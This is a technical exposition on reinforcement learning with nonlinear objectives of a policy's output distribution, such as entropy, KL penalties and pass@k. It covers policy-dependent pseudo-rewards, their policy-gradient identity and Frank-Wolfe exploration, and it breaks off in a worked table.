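# Reducing smooth functionals of a policy to reinforcement learning with a policy-dependent reward

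## Objectives that depend on a policy's whole output distribution

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a high numerical score, called its reward. In the standard version, someone fixes the reward for each action or finished output in advance, and training raises the average reward. Game-playing programs, robot controllers and many language models are trained this way.

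Some goals can't be expressed as a fixed reward for each output. An engineer may want an exploring robot to spread its time evenly over a building, or a chatbot to give varied answers when people ask it for a baby name. Variety is a property of the whole distribution of answers, so it can't be judged from a single answer. A functional is a function that takes a whole distribution as input and returns one number, and goals like these are functionals of the system's behaviour. Reinforcement learning can still be used to pursue them if the reward for each output is the rate at which the goal would improve if that output became slightly more likely (the functional derivative). This rate depends on how the system currently behaves, so the reward has to change during training.

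### States, policies and occupancy measures

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution $d_0$ over starting states, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for the next state, which depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to each action in each state. A reward function $r(s,a)$ scores each state-action pair, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the largest

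$$J(\pi) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t).$$

Most of the theory works with a different form of the same quantity. Define the occupancy measure of a policy as the discounted share of time it spends in each state-action pair:

$$d_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the entries sum to one, so $d_\pi$ is a probability distribution. Now write the expectation in $J$ as a sum over state-action pairs and swap the order of the two sums. The result is

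$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,d_\pi(s,a) = \langle r, d_\pi\rangle,$$

an inner product of a reward vector and an occupancy vector. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, take this as their statement of the reinforcement learning problem.

Not every distribution over state-action pairs is the occupancy measure of some policy. The weight on a state $s'$ has to match the weight that flows into it, either from other states or from the start:

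$$\sum_{a'} d(s',a') = \gamma\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,P(s' \mid s,a) + (1-\gamma)\,d_0(s').$$

These equations and the requirement that no entry be negative are linear in $d$, so the admissible occupancies form a polytope (a convex body with flat faces), usually written $\mathcal{K}$. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a linear function over $\mathcal{K}$. Each point of $\mathcal{K}$ also gives a policy $\pi(a \mid s) = d(s,a)/\sum_{a'} d(s,a')$, so a search over occupancies can find anything that a search over policies would.

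Each point on the straight line between two occupancy measures in $\mathcal{K}$ is the occupancy measure of a mixture of their policies. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan et al., 2019) uses such mixture policies, which draw one of several policies at random at the start and follow it throughout. If a mixture picks $\pi_1$ or $\pi_2$ with equal chance, its occupancy measure is exactly the average of $d_{\pi_1}$ and $d_{\pi_2}$.

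### A language model as the one-step case

Most of this machinery is unnecessary for a language model. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompt $x$ as the state and the complete response $y$ as a single action. The model is then a policy $\pi(y \mid x)$, and the episode ends after one response, with reward $r(x,y)$. A model that works through many rounds of tool use needs the full MDP again. If prompts are drawn from a distribution $\mu$, the occupancy measure is $\mu(x)\,\pi(y \mid x)$. For one fixed prompt, it is the response distribution, and the flow equations reduce to the condition that probabilities sum to one, because no action influences a later state.

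This makes the one-step case the best place to see what goes wrong with a fixed score.

### Linear and nonlinear objectives

Expected reward is linear in the response distribution. For example, an equal mixture of two distributions has an expected reward equal to the average of their expected rewards. This holds for any fixed score, however complex the program or human judgement that produces it.

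The entropy $H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y)$ measures how spread out a distribution is, and it is not the average of any fixed per-output score. With two possible responses, A and B, a policy that always gives A has zero entropy, and so does one that always gives B. A fixed score that averaged to entropy would therefore have to be zero for both responses, so its average under a half-and-half mixture would also be zero. But the mixture's entropy is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, the highest value possible with two responses. Entropy is instead the average of $-\log\pi(y)$, a score that depends on the policy.

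The same functional, entropy, can serve different purposes. Hazan and colleagues maximise the entropy of the states an agent visits, to make it explore when it has no reward to guide it. This differs from the entropy of the actions within each state, which many reinforcement learning algorithms add as a bonus, because an agent can act very randomly and still stay near its starting point. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) considers the distribution of a language model's final answers, ignoring the reasoning that leads to them. Here one may want high entropy for diversity or low entropy for coherence.

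A distance to a target distribution is nonlinear for much the same reason. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) uses such a distance for imitation learning. Its objective is the negative squared distance $-\lVert d_\pi - d_{\text{expert}}\rVert_2^2$ between the learner's occupancy measure and an expert's, summed over time steps. If the expert gives A half the time and B half the time, a policy that always gives the same answer imitates it poorly, but an equal mixture of the two such policies matches it exactly. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to image generators. It keeps an ordinary reward for each image and subtracts a penalty that grows as the whole distribution of generated images moves away from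 that of the pretrained model.

Pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts at a prompt is correct, comes from testing language models on mathematics and code. With one attempt, the objective is linear because it is the average of a correctness score. With two, it is nonlinear. A policy that always fails scores 0 and one that always succeeds scores 1, but one that succeeds half the time scores 0.75, where a linear objective would give 0.5. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) describes pass@k as a concave function of the success probability on each prompt. Pass@k is a milder case than entropy because, on a single prompt, it rises whenever the success probability rises, so a fixed reward for correctness already has the right optimum even though the objective is nonlinear.

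The fourth example is so common in language model training that people seldom think of it as nonlinear. Developers usually maximise

$$F(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right],$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this round of training, the KL divergence measures how far the new model has drifted from it, and $\beta$ sets the price of drift. The reward term is linear in $\pi$ and the KL term is not. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why the penalty matters. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, or on a few texts that tie, even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

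### Concave and smooth

Two properties make nonlinear objectives manageable. A functional $F$ is concave if mixing never hurts, in the sense that

$$F(\alpha d + (1-\alpha)d') \;\ge\; \alpha F(d) + (1-\alpha)F(d')$$

for any two distributions $d, d'$ and any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A linear functional satisfies this with equality. Over a convex set such as $\mathcal{K}$, a concave functional has no local maximum that falls short of the global one. Entropy, the negative squared distance and the KL-penalised reward are all concave in the distribution, and so is pass@k for each prompt. The sign matters here: asking for low entropy instead of high entropy turns a concave objective into a convex one, and the guarantee goes. Much of the literature minimises a convex cost $f$, which is the same problem with $F=-f$. An MDP with such a goal is a convex MDP, and Lin and colleagues call the field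 concave utility reinforcement learning.

Smoothness limits how fast the gradient can change. Lin and colleagues require a constant $L$ such that

$$\lVert\nabla F(d)-\nabla F(d')\rVert_\infty \;\le\; L\,\lVert d-d'\rVert_1 .$$

The left side has the largest change in any entry of the gradient, and the right side has the total change in the distribution. When the entries of the gradient serve as rewards, $L$ bounds how quickly those rewards change as the policy moves. For a fixed reward, $L=0$ and the rewards never change. For the squared distance, Lin and colleagues give $L=2$. For pass@k, differentiating the success formula twice gives a bound of $k(k-1)$, which is 90 for ten attempts and 9,900 for a hundred.

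Entropy is not smooth, as Hazan and colleagues acknowledge. Its gradient contains $-\log d$, which grows without limit as an output's probability goes to zero. The standard fix adds a small constant $\tau$ inside the logarithm. In Lin and colleagues' version this gives $L = 1/\tau$, so a closer approximation to true entropy requires a larger $L$. The KL penalty has the same problem at zero probability. This problem is common in language models, since nearly all possible responses have probabilities very close to zero.

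### Concave in the occupancy measure, not in the policy

$F$ can still be non-concave in the policy's parameters. Hazan and colleagues show this with an MDP of six states arranged in a triangle, with one state at the top, two in the middle row and three at the bottom. From each state in the upper two rows, the agent steps down to the left or right, and once it reaches the bottom it stays where it is. With $\gamma$ close to 1, the agent spends nearly all of the discounted time in the bottom row, so maximising entropy means reaching the three bottom states equally often.

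Two different policies maximize the entropy of the distribution over the bottom states by reaching each of the three with probability 1/3. Policy $\pi_1$ goes left from the top with probability 2/3, splits evenly at the left middle state, and always goes right at the right middle state. Policy $\pi_2$ is its mirror image. Averaging the two policies state by state gives a policy $\pi_0$ that splits evenly at the top, goes left with probability 3/4 at the left middle state, and goes right with probability 3/4 at the right middle state. It reaches the bottom states with probabilities (3/8, 1/4, 3/8), so the entropy drops from about 1.099 to about 1.082. If the entropy of the state distribution were concave in $\pi$, it could not be lower at $\pi_0$ than at both $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, so it is not concave.

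The mixture policy, which flips one coin at the start and then follows $\pi_1$ or $\pi_2$ to the end, still reaches the three states equally often. $\pi_1$ visits the left middle state twice as often as $\pi_2$, so its even split there should get twice the weight. Dividing occupancies as above applies this weighting and gives a probability of 2/3 for going left, whereas the plain average gave 3/4. A single ordinary policy can thus match the mixture's state distribution, but averaging action probabilities doesn't produce that policy.

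In the one-step case, the occupancy measure is linear in $\pi(y \mid x)$, so an objective that is concave in the occupancy measure is also concave in the policy. It may still not be concave in the model's parameters, even if it is just expected reward, because a language model turns scores into probabilities through the softmax function. With one correct and one incorrect response, the success probability is $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, where $\theta$ is the difference between their scores. This probability is 0.018 at $\theta=-4$ and 0.5 at $\theta=0$. A concave function would be at least the average of these, 0.259, at the midpoint $\theta=-2$, but the probability there is only 0.119. Huang and colleagues prove that this lack of concavity can seriously hinder training. In their example, the starting model gives an optimal response at least one time in six, but gradient ascent with exact gradients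 first drives that probability exponentially close to zero, while the expected reward rises the whole time.

Even without concavity, every point where the gradient vanishes is a global optimum if parameters and occupancy measures correspond one to one and the correspondence is well enough behaved. Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2020) call this hidden convexity in *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*. Policies that store a separate probability for every state-action pair meet the condition, provided every state has some chance of being the starting state. Neural networks do not meet it in general, since many settings of the weights produce the same policy.

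### Whether this still counts as reinforcement learning

Korbak and colleagues show how the KL-penalised objective can pass for an ordinary one. Define a new reward

$$r'_\pi(y) = r(y) + \beta\big(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) - \log\pi(y)\big),$$

and $F(\pi)$ is exactly the expected value of $r'_\pi$. But $\pi$ appears inside the reward, and every training step changes it. If the reward must be rewritten whenever the policy changes, has the problem been reduced to reinforcement learning?

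Korbak and colleagues think that calling the optimization of such an objective reinforcement learning explains nothing, because the label is correct for one choice of reward but gives no reason for choosing it. Zahavy and colleagues prove that any algorithm for the ordinary reinforcement learning problem can serve as a subroutine for the convex problem. They also prove that a fixed reward is not enough in general. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, say that standard methods such as GRPO, which samples several responses to a prompt and scores each against the group's average, do not apply directly to a nonlinear objective. Their own method is still GRPO, but with a reward recomputed from the current samples.

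Much of the dispute here is about what "reduce" means, since there is little disagreement about the mathematics. Complexity theory uses the word in two senses. A many-one reduction translates a problem into a single instance of another problem, whose answer gives the answer to the original. A Turing reduction may call a solver for the other problem many times and choose each instance based on earlier answers. A reward that changes with the policy can at best give a Turing reduction. Whether that is good enough depends on how many calls it takes, whether anyone can compute the next reward from samples, and how many of the standard reinforcement learning tools still work. Zhang and colleagues point out that the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state in terms of the values of its successors and underlies methods such as Q-learning, fails for a general $F$ because $F$ is not a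 sum of rewards over time. The equation does hold within a single round if the reward is kept fixed for that round.

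## The gradient of a smooth objective as an expected pseudo-reward

The gradient of a smooth objective is an ordinary policy gradient, the kind that standard algorithms estimate from samples, with the functional derivative in place of the reward. The gradient is the same for people who disagree about whether a policy-dependent reward still counts as reinforcement learning. The proof uses little more than the chain rule.

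### The functional derivative

Take a single prompt with finitely many possible responses, so that a policy $\pi$ is just a list of probabilities. Mix a little of another policy $\pi'$ into it, which gives $\pi+\varepsilon(\pi'-\pi)$. The functional derivative of $F$ at $\pi$ is a function $r_\pi$ on responses such that

$$\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}F\big(\pi+\varepsilon(\pi'-\pi)\big)\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}=\sum_y r_\pi(y)\,\big(\pi'(y)-\pi(y)\big)$$

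for every $\pi'$. The left side is the rate at which the objective changes as the mixing starts. The equation requires this rate to split into separate contributions, one per response, and $r_\pi(y)$ is the contribution per unit of probability. Used as a reward, $r_\pi$ is the pseudo-reward.

If $\pi'$ always gives the response $y$, the right side becomes $r_\pi(y)-\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_\pi]$. So a response has an above-average pseudo-reward exactly when $F$ would rise if we scaled all the policy's probabilities down slightly and added the freed probability to that response. *Probability Functional Descent* (Chu, Blanchet and Glynn, 2019) takes this definition from a calculus that Richard von Mises developed for statistics in 1947, and calls $r_\pi$ the influence function.

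The definition fixes $r_\pi$ only up to an additive constant, because the differences $\pi'(y)-\pi(y)$ sum to zero. In practice, one can compute $r_\pi$ by differentiating $F$ with respect to each $\pi(y)$ as if the probabilities could vary independently. The result is the reward itself when $F$ is expected reward, but it depends on $\pi$ when $F$ is nonlinear.

### From the derivative to the policy gradient

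Now let the policy depend on parameters $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network. A small change in $\theta$ moves each probability at the rate $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y)$. These rates sum to zero, since the probabilities go on summing to one, so the definition above applies to them as well:

$$\nabla_\theta F(\pi_\theta)=\sum_y r_{\pi_\theta}(y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y).$$

The derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y)=\pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$, and substituting this turns the sum into an expectation:

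$$\nabla_\theta F(\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r_{\pi_\theta}(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\,\big].$$

REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient algorithm, estimates this quantity when the reward is $r_\pi$. It samples responses, multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by that response's score, and averages the results. An existing training program therefore needs only a new scoring function.

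This argument has a small gap, because the definition covers straight lines from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, whereas changing $\theta$ moves the policy along a curve. If there are finitely many responses and $F$ is continuously differentiable, the ordinary multivariable chain rule closes the gap. For continuous outputs such as images, Chu and colleagues assume that the functional derivative varies continuously with the distribution. This implies a stronger kind of differentiability, which allows the direction of movement to change slightly as the step shrinks.

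### Why the reward stays fixed during differentiation

It's tempting to read the formula as saying that one should maximise the average pseudo-reward. But the average depends on $\theta$ in two places, and the product rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,r_{\pi_\theta}(y)=\underbrace{\sum_y r_{\pi_\theta}(y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y)}_{\nabla_\theta F}+\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta r_{\pi_\theta}(y).$$

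Only the first term is the gradient of $F$, so an algorithm has to compute the pseudo-reward at the current policy and then treat it as a constant. Passaro and colleagues compare this to the chain rule, which evaluates the outer derivative at the current point without differentiating it again. For their image generators, they do not backpropagate through the distance between distributions or the network that extracts image features for that distance.

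Keeping the second term can change the policy that the algorithm converges to. Suppose the aim is to match an expert's response distribution $q$, with $F(\pi)=-\sum_y(\pi(y)-q(y))^2$ and pseudo-reward $-2(\pi(y)-q(y))$. $F$ is largest at $\pi=q$, but the average pseudo-reward is largest halfway between $q$ and the uniform distribution. If the expert answers A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, an algorithm that differentiates through its reward ends up answering A only 70% of the time.

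The free constant in $r_\pi$ causes no such trouble. Adding the same number to every pseudo-reward does not change the gradient, because $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)]=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y)=0$. Reinforcement learning practitioners have long used this fact to reduce noise by subtracting a baseline, typically the average reward, from each reward. Passaro and colleagues identify the constant with this baseline, which allows them to centre their distributional reward within each group of samples.

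### A worked example with three answers

Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the objective $F$ is entropy. Differentiating $F$ with respect to $\pi(y)$ gives the pseudo-reward $r_\pi(y)=-\log\pi(y)-1$. The constant $-1$ doesn't affect the policy gradient. The values of $-\log\pi(y)$ are 0.357, 1.609 and 2.303, and their average under the policy is the entropy, 0.802. Subtracting this average leaves centred pseudo-rewards of about −0.445, 0.808 and 1.501.

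Let the parameters be logits, the scores $\theta_1,\theta_2,\theta_3$ that go into the softmax function. Raising $\theta_j$ changes $\log\pi(y)$ at the rate $1-\pi(j)$ if $y=j$ and $-\pi(j)$ otherwise, so the policy gradient simplifies to

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial\theta_j}=\pi(j)\,\big(r_\pi(j)-\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_\pi]\big).$$

| Answer | Probability | Centred pseudo-reward | Logit gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
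| 1 | 0.7 | −0.445 | −0.312 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.808 | 0.162 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.501 | 0.150 |

The rarest answer has by far the highest pseudo-reward, yet its logit gradient is slightly smaller than that of the second answer, because the model samples it half as often. A step of 0.1 along this gradient moves the probabilities to about 0.690, 0.207 and 0.103. The rise in entropy predicted from the gradient is 0.0146, and the actual rise is 0.0145.

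A long step is another matter. The policy that maximises these three pseudo-rewards outright always gives the third answer, and its entropy is zero. The pseudo-reward describes $F$ near the current policy only, and as Chu and colleagues note, one has to compute it again once the policy has moved. For a concave $F$ with smoothness constant $L$, the error has a definite sign and size:

$$0\;\le\; F(\pi)+\sum_y r_\pi(y)\big(\pi'(y)-\pi(y)\big)-F(\pi')\;\le\;\tfrac{L}{2}\lVert\pi'-\pi\rVert_1^2 .$$

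The pseudo-reward never underestimates the gain from changing the policy, and it overestimates by at most an amount that grows with the square of the distance between the old and new policies. The gradient identity needs only differentiability, but smoothness affects how far the policy can move before the reward becomes unreliable. In each round $t$, Takakura and colleagues therefore add a penalty $\tfrac{1}{\eta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)$ to keep the new policy close to $\pi_t$, the policy at which they computed the reward.

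### The average pseudo-reward is not the objective

For a fixed reward, the average score on a training curve is the objective. For a pseudo-reward it generally isn't, even after settling the constant by taking plain partial derivatives. Suppose $F$ is homogeneous of degree $n$, meaning that multiplying all the probabilities by $t$ multiplies $F$ by $t^n$. Differentiating $F(t\pi)=t^nF(\pi)$ with respect to $t$ at $t=1$ gives Euler's identity,

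$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_\pi]=\sum_y\pi(y)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial\pi(y)}=n\,F(\pi).$$

Expected reward has degree 1, so its mean pseudo-reward equals the objective. Passaro and colleagues give an example of degree 2. They represent each image by a feature vector $z(x)$ and penalise half the squared length of the average vector $m$, which is large when the images resemble each other. The pseudo-reward for an image is then $-z(x)^\top m$, which is higher the less the image's features resemble the average. Its mean is $-\lVert m\rVert^2$, twice the objective $-\tfrac12\lVert m\rVert^2$.

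Entropy isn't homogeneous, and its partial derivatives average to $F-1$. In the three-answer example, this average is −0.198, while the entropy is 0.802. Dropping the $-1$ from each derivative makes the average equal the entropy. For any functional, adding the right constant to every partial derivative makes their average equal $F$, but that constant generally depends on the policy. A centred pseudo-reward always averages zero, however well training is going, so anyone monitoring such a run has to estimate $F$ separately.

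For concave objectives there is an exact expression for the gap. The Fenchel dual of $F$ is another functional, one that takes a reward function $z$ as its input: $F^*(z)=\min_p\{\mathbb{E}_p[z]-F(p)\}$, with the minimum over all distributions $p$. Because $F$ lies below its linear approximation at $\pi$, the minimum for $z=r_\pi$ falls at $p=\pi$, and so

$$F(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_\pi]-F^*(r_\pi).$$

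Chu and colleagues prove the counterpart of this for convex costs and use it to find the functional derivative when no formula is available. Restated for a concave $F$, their method trains a network $\varphi$ to minimise $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\varphi]-F^*(\varphi)$, and the minimiser is a valid pseudo-reward.

### The KL penalty as a familiar case

Language model developers have used a pseudo-reward for years, usually without the name. In the KL-penalised objective, where $\beta$ is the price of drift, the reward term contributes $r(y)$. Each term $\pi(y)\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ of the KL divergence has derivative $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))+1$. Together,

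$$r_\pi(y)=r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-\beta .$$

This is the policy-dependent reward that Korbak and colleagues wrote down, apart from the constant $-\beta$, which drops out of the gradient. With $\beta=0.1$, a response that is five times as likely as under the reference model has its reward lowered by about 0.16.

The formula also gives the optimum. At a maximum where every response keeps some probability, no shift of probability between responses can increase the objective, so all responses must have the same pseudo-reward. Solving for $\pi$ gives $\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Passaro and colleagues show that the solution keeps this form when a general concave functional replaces expected reward, with the functional's derivative at $\pi^*$ replacing $r(y)$ in the exponent. Because $\pi^*$ then appears on both sides of the equation, they approach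 the solution by gradient steps instead of evaluating it directly.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compares two places to put the log-ratio in the code. The first is the recipe derived above, which adds the log-ratio to the reward and blocks any gradient through it. This gives the correct gradient on average. The second adds the log-ratio to the training loss and differentiates it there. Automatic differentiation can't follow the dependence of the samples on $\theta$, so it returns only the second term of the product rule, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla_\theta r_\pi]$. For the log-ratio, this term is a multiple of $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta]$, which is zero. On average, the model therefore trains without a KL penalty, and the log-ratio only adds noise to the gradient.

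Shah and colleagues tested this by training two open models on mathematics problems with several values of $\beta$. Training with the log-ratio in the loss became unstable at two of the values for Qwen2.5-7B and at all but one for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Setups with correct gradients produced models that performed better, including on science questions unlike the training problems.

Many GRPO implementations put a different expression in the loss, $u-1-\log u$ with $u=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$ for each token. Its average is exactly the KL divergence and it is less noisy than the log-ratio, but its gradient is also wrong. In the one-step case, the gradient is $-\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$, which is the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, the divergence with its arguments swapped. Training with this expression was stable in these experiments,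 but it optimises a different functional from the one the developers wrote down.

### Markov decision processes

When actions influence later states, $F$ is a function of the occupancy measure $d_\pi$ and the pseudo-reward is its gradient there, $r_\pi(s,a)=\partial F/\partial d(s,a)$ at $d=d_\pi$. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta F(d_{\pi_\theta})=\sum_{s,a}r_\pi(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta d_{\pi_\theta}(s,a).$$

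With $r_\pi$ frozen, the right side is the gradient of the ordinary return $\langle r_\pi,d_{\pi_\theta}\rangle$. The policy gradient theorem, a standard result for fixed rewards, already expresses that gradient in a form one can sample:

$$\nabla_\theta F(d_{\pi_\theta})=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_\pi}\big[\,Q^\pi_{r_\pi}(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\big],$$

where $Q^\pi_{r_\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected discounted sum of pseudo-rewards after taking action $a$ in state $s$. A robot that maximises the entropy of its position thus gets credit for walking down a dull corridor if the corridor leads to rooms it seldom visits.

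In a general MDP, the free constant must be the same for all state-action pairs, because a constant that varied by state would change which states are worth reaching. In the one-step case, the constant can differ for each prompt because a language model has no influence on which prompts it receives.

### What each version has to estimate

To use the identity, we need $r_\pi$. For the entropy or KL divergence of complete responses, we can compute it exactly with a language model, since the model gives the probability of any response it samples. In an MDP, the agent's occupancy measure is usually unknown, and papers have dealt with this in several ways.

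Chu and colleagues state the theorem for general distributions and leave the choice of estimator open. Their procedure alternates between estimating the functional derivative and changing the distribution to improve the derivative's average under it. They show that several existing methods fit this pattern. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces images and a second, the discriminator, is trained to tell them from real ones. The discriminator's output gives an estimate of the functional derivative of a distance between the distributions of generated and real images. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the functional derivative with respect to the policy is the advantage (how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state), weighted by how often the state occurs, and the policy gradient theorem follows as a corollary.

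Zhang and colleagues wrote down the chain rule for occupancy measures in 2020 but doubted that anyone could use it directly, because estimates of distributions over large spaces converge slowly. Their variational policy gradient theorem avoids the explicit estimate. Write $V(\theta;z)=\langle z,d_{\pi_\theta}\rangle$ for the ordinary return under a trial reward $z$. Then

$$\nabla_\theta F(d_{\pi_\theta})=\lim_{\delta\to0^+}\arg\max_x\inf_z\Big\{V(\theta;z)+\delta\,\nabla_\theta V(\theta;z)^\top x-F^*(z)-\tfrac{\delta}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2\Big\}.$$

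The first two terms add up to the return under $z$ of the occupancy measure $d_{\pi_\theta}$ shifted by $\delta$ times its rate of change in the direction $x$. By duality, minimising over $z$ gives $F$ at this shifted measure. Maximising over $x$ then finds the direction in which $F$ rises fastest, and the term $-\tfrac{\delta}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2$ keeps $x$ finite. As $\delta$ approaches zero, the maximising $x$ approaches the gradient given by the chain rule.

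The method needs estimates of the return and the policy gradient for each trial reward, plus the gradient of $F^*$. Its typical error falls as $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ sampled episodes, provided the gradient of $F$ is bounded and smooth. Zhang and colleagues tested it on a grid world with 16 states, where the estimates came to point in almost the same direction as the true gradient. They obtained the true gradient using the chain rule with a large number of simulated episodes, so applying the chain rule directly was also workable at this scale.

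A year later, Zhang, Ni and colleagues took that direct route in *On the Convergence and Sample Efficiency of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient Method* (2021). The policy gradient theorem gives the product of $\nabla_\theta d_\pi$ with any reward vector, so they never have to build the full table of derivatives, which has one entry for every combination of parameter and state-action pair. They estimate the occupancy measure from discounted visit counts over a batch of episodes, evaluate $\nabla F$ at the estimate, and run REINFORCE with the result as the reward, which they call a quasi-reward.

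*Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2023) presents the direct form as a policy gradient theorem, with the $Q$-values shown above. It requires estimates of the occupancy measure and the $Q$-values, which can both come from the same episodes. The paper argues that the occupancy measure should be no harder to estimate than the $Q$-values, since it is just the mean of a random variable. That is reasonable for a small table of states, but it doesn't address the concern about large spaces, and the paper has no experiments.

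The paper's proposal for large spaces also contains a mistake. It updates each state's occupancy from that of the next state, whereas the flow equations add up the weight arriving from earlier states. If an agent starts in state A, moves to B and stays there, the proposed update converges to zero for B, even though the agent spends nearly all its time there. The theorem doesn't depend on this update.

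Huang and Jiang, in *Occupancy-based Policy Gradient* (2024), do without $Q$-values altogether. They work with a fixed number of steps and track $\nabla_\theta\log d_h(s)$, the sensitivity of the probability of being in state $s$ at step $h$. This obeys a recursion:

$$\nabla_\theta\log d_h(s')=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)+\nabla_\theta\log d_{h-1}(s)\,\big|\,s_h=s'\big],$$

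where $s$ and $a$ are the state and action one step earlier. A conditional expectation is what least-squares regression estimates, so they fit one regression per step. Multiplying the result by the pseudo-reward and averaging over visited states gives the gradient of any differentiable functional.

Going from expected return to a general $F$ changes one line of their algorithm, but that line now also needs an estimate of the occupancy measure, which they fit by maximum likelihood. The regression has to predict one number per policy parameter for every state, and their bound on the number of episodes grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so the method looks impractical for a network with billions of weights.

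### Where the identity fails

Some concave objectives have kinks. With two possible responses, $F(\pi)=\min(\pi(A),\pi(B))$ has one at its optimum, the even split. Moving from there towards either response lowers $F$ at the rate 1/2. But the definition of $r_\pi$ requires the two rates to be opposite, so $F$ has no functional derivative at that point.

Realistic objectives have the same problem. Takakura and colleagues consider maximising the lowest of several scores, an objective with a kink wherever two scores tie for lowest, and they also offer a smoothed minimum. Zhang and colleagues (2020) consider an exploration objective, the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that records how well the agent has covered a set of features. When that eigenvalue is unique, the pseudo-reward exists and rewards the agent for visiting the least-covered direction. When several eigenvalues tie for smallest, every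 weighted average of the rewards for the tied directions is a candidate pseudo-reward, and a corresponding set replaces the gradient.

Derivatives can also be infinite, as the derivative of entropy is when a response has probability zero. Chu and colleagues' theorem excludes this case because it requires the functional derivative to be continuous on a compact space, and therefore bounded. The error bounds in both papers by Zhang and colleagues also assume a bounded gradient, even though both papers use maximum-entropy exploration as a main example.

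A softmax policy never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so the identity holds at every setting of its logits. Very unlikely responses still cause difficulty, however. A response with a probability of one in a million has a pseudo-reward of about 13.8 before centring, but its logit gradient is only around 0.00001, because the factor $\pi(y)$ shrinks much faster than the logarithm grows. Training from samples will almost never draw that response, so its large pseudo-reward will almost never enter the gradient estimate.

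## The case that a standard solver is enough: Frank-Wolfe and maximum-entropy exploration

In the three-answer example, an ordinary solver given the entropy pseudo-rewards would return a policy that always gives the rarest answer and so has zero entropy. The same solver can still maximise entropy if we mix a little of each policy it returns into the current one and then recompute the reward. This is the Frank-Wolfe method, which Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956 for quadratic programming. Hazan and colleagues apply it to reinforcement learning and prove how many calls to the solver it needs. Their argument is the most direct case that standard reinforcement learning is enough, because it works with any solver that finds a nearly optimal policy for a fixed reward.

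### Frank-Wolfe on three answers

Suppose a policy gives answers 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The best response always gives answer 3. Mixing it in with a weight of 10% changes the probabilities to 0.63, 0.18 and 0.19 and raises the entropy from 0.802 to 0.915. Answer 2 is now the rarest, so the best response at the next step always gives answer 2, and the solver keeps alternating between answers 2 and 3.

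| Step | Answer added | Probabilities | Entropy | Distance to maximum | Best-response gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.700, 0.200, 0.100 | 0.802 | 0.297 | 1.501 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.630, 0.180, 0.190 | 0.915 | 0.183 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.567, 0.262, 0.171 | 0.975 | 0.124 | 0.791 |
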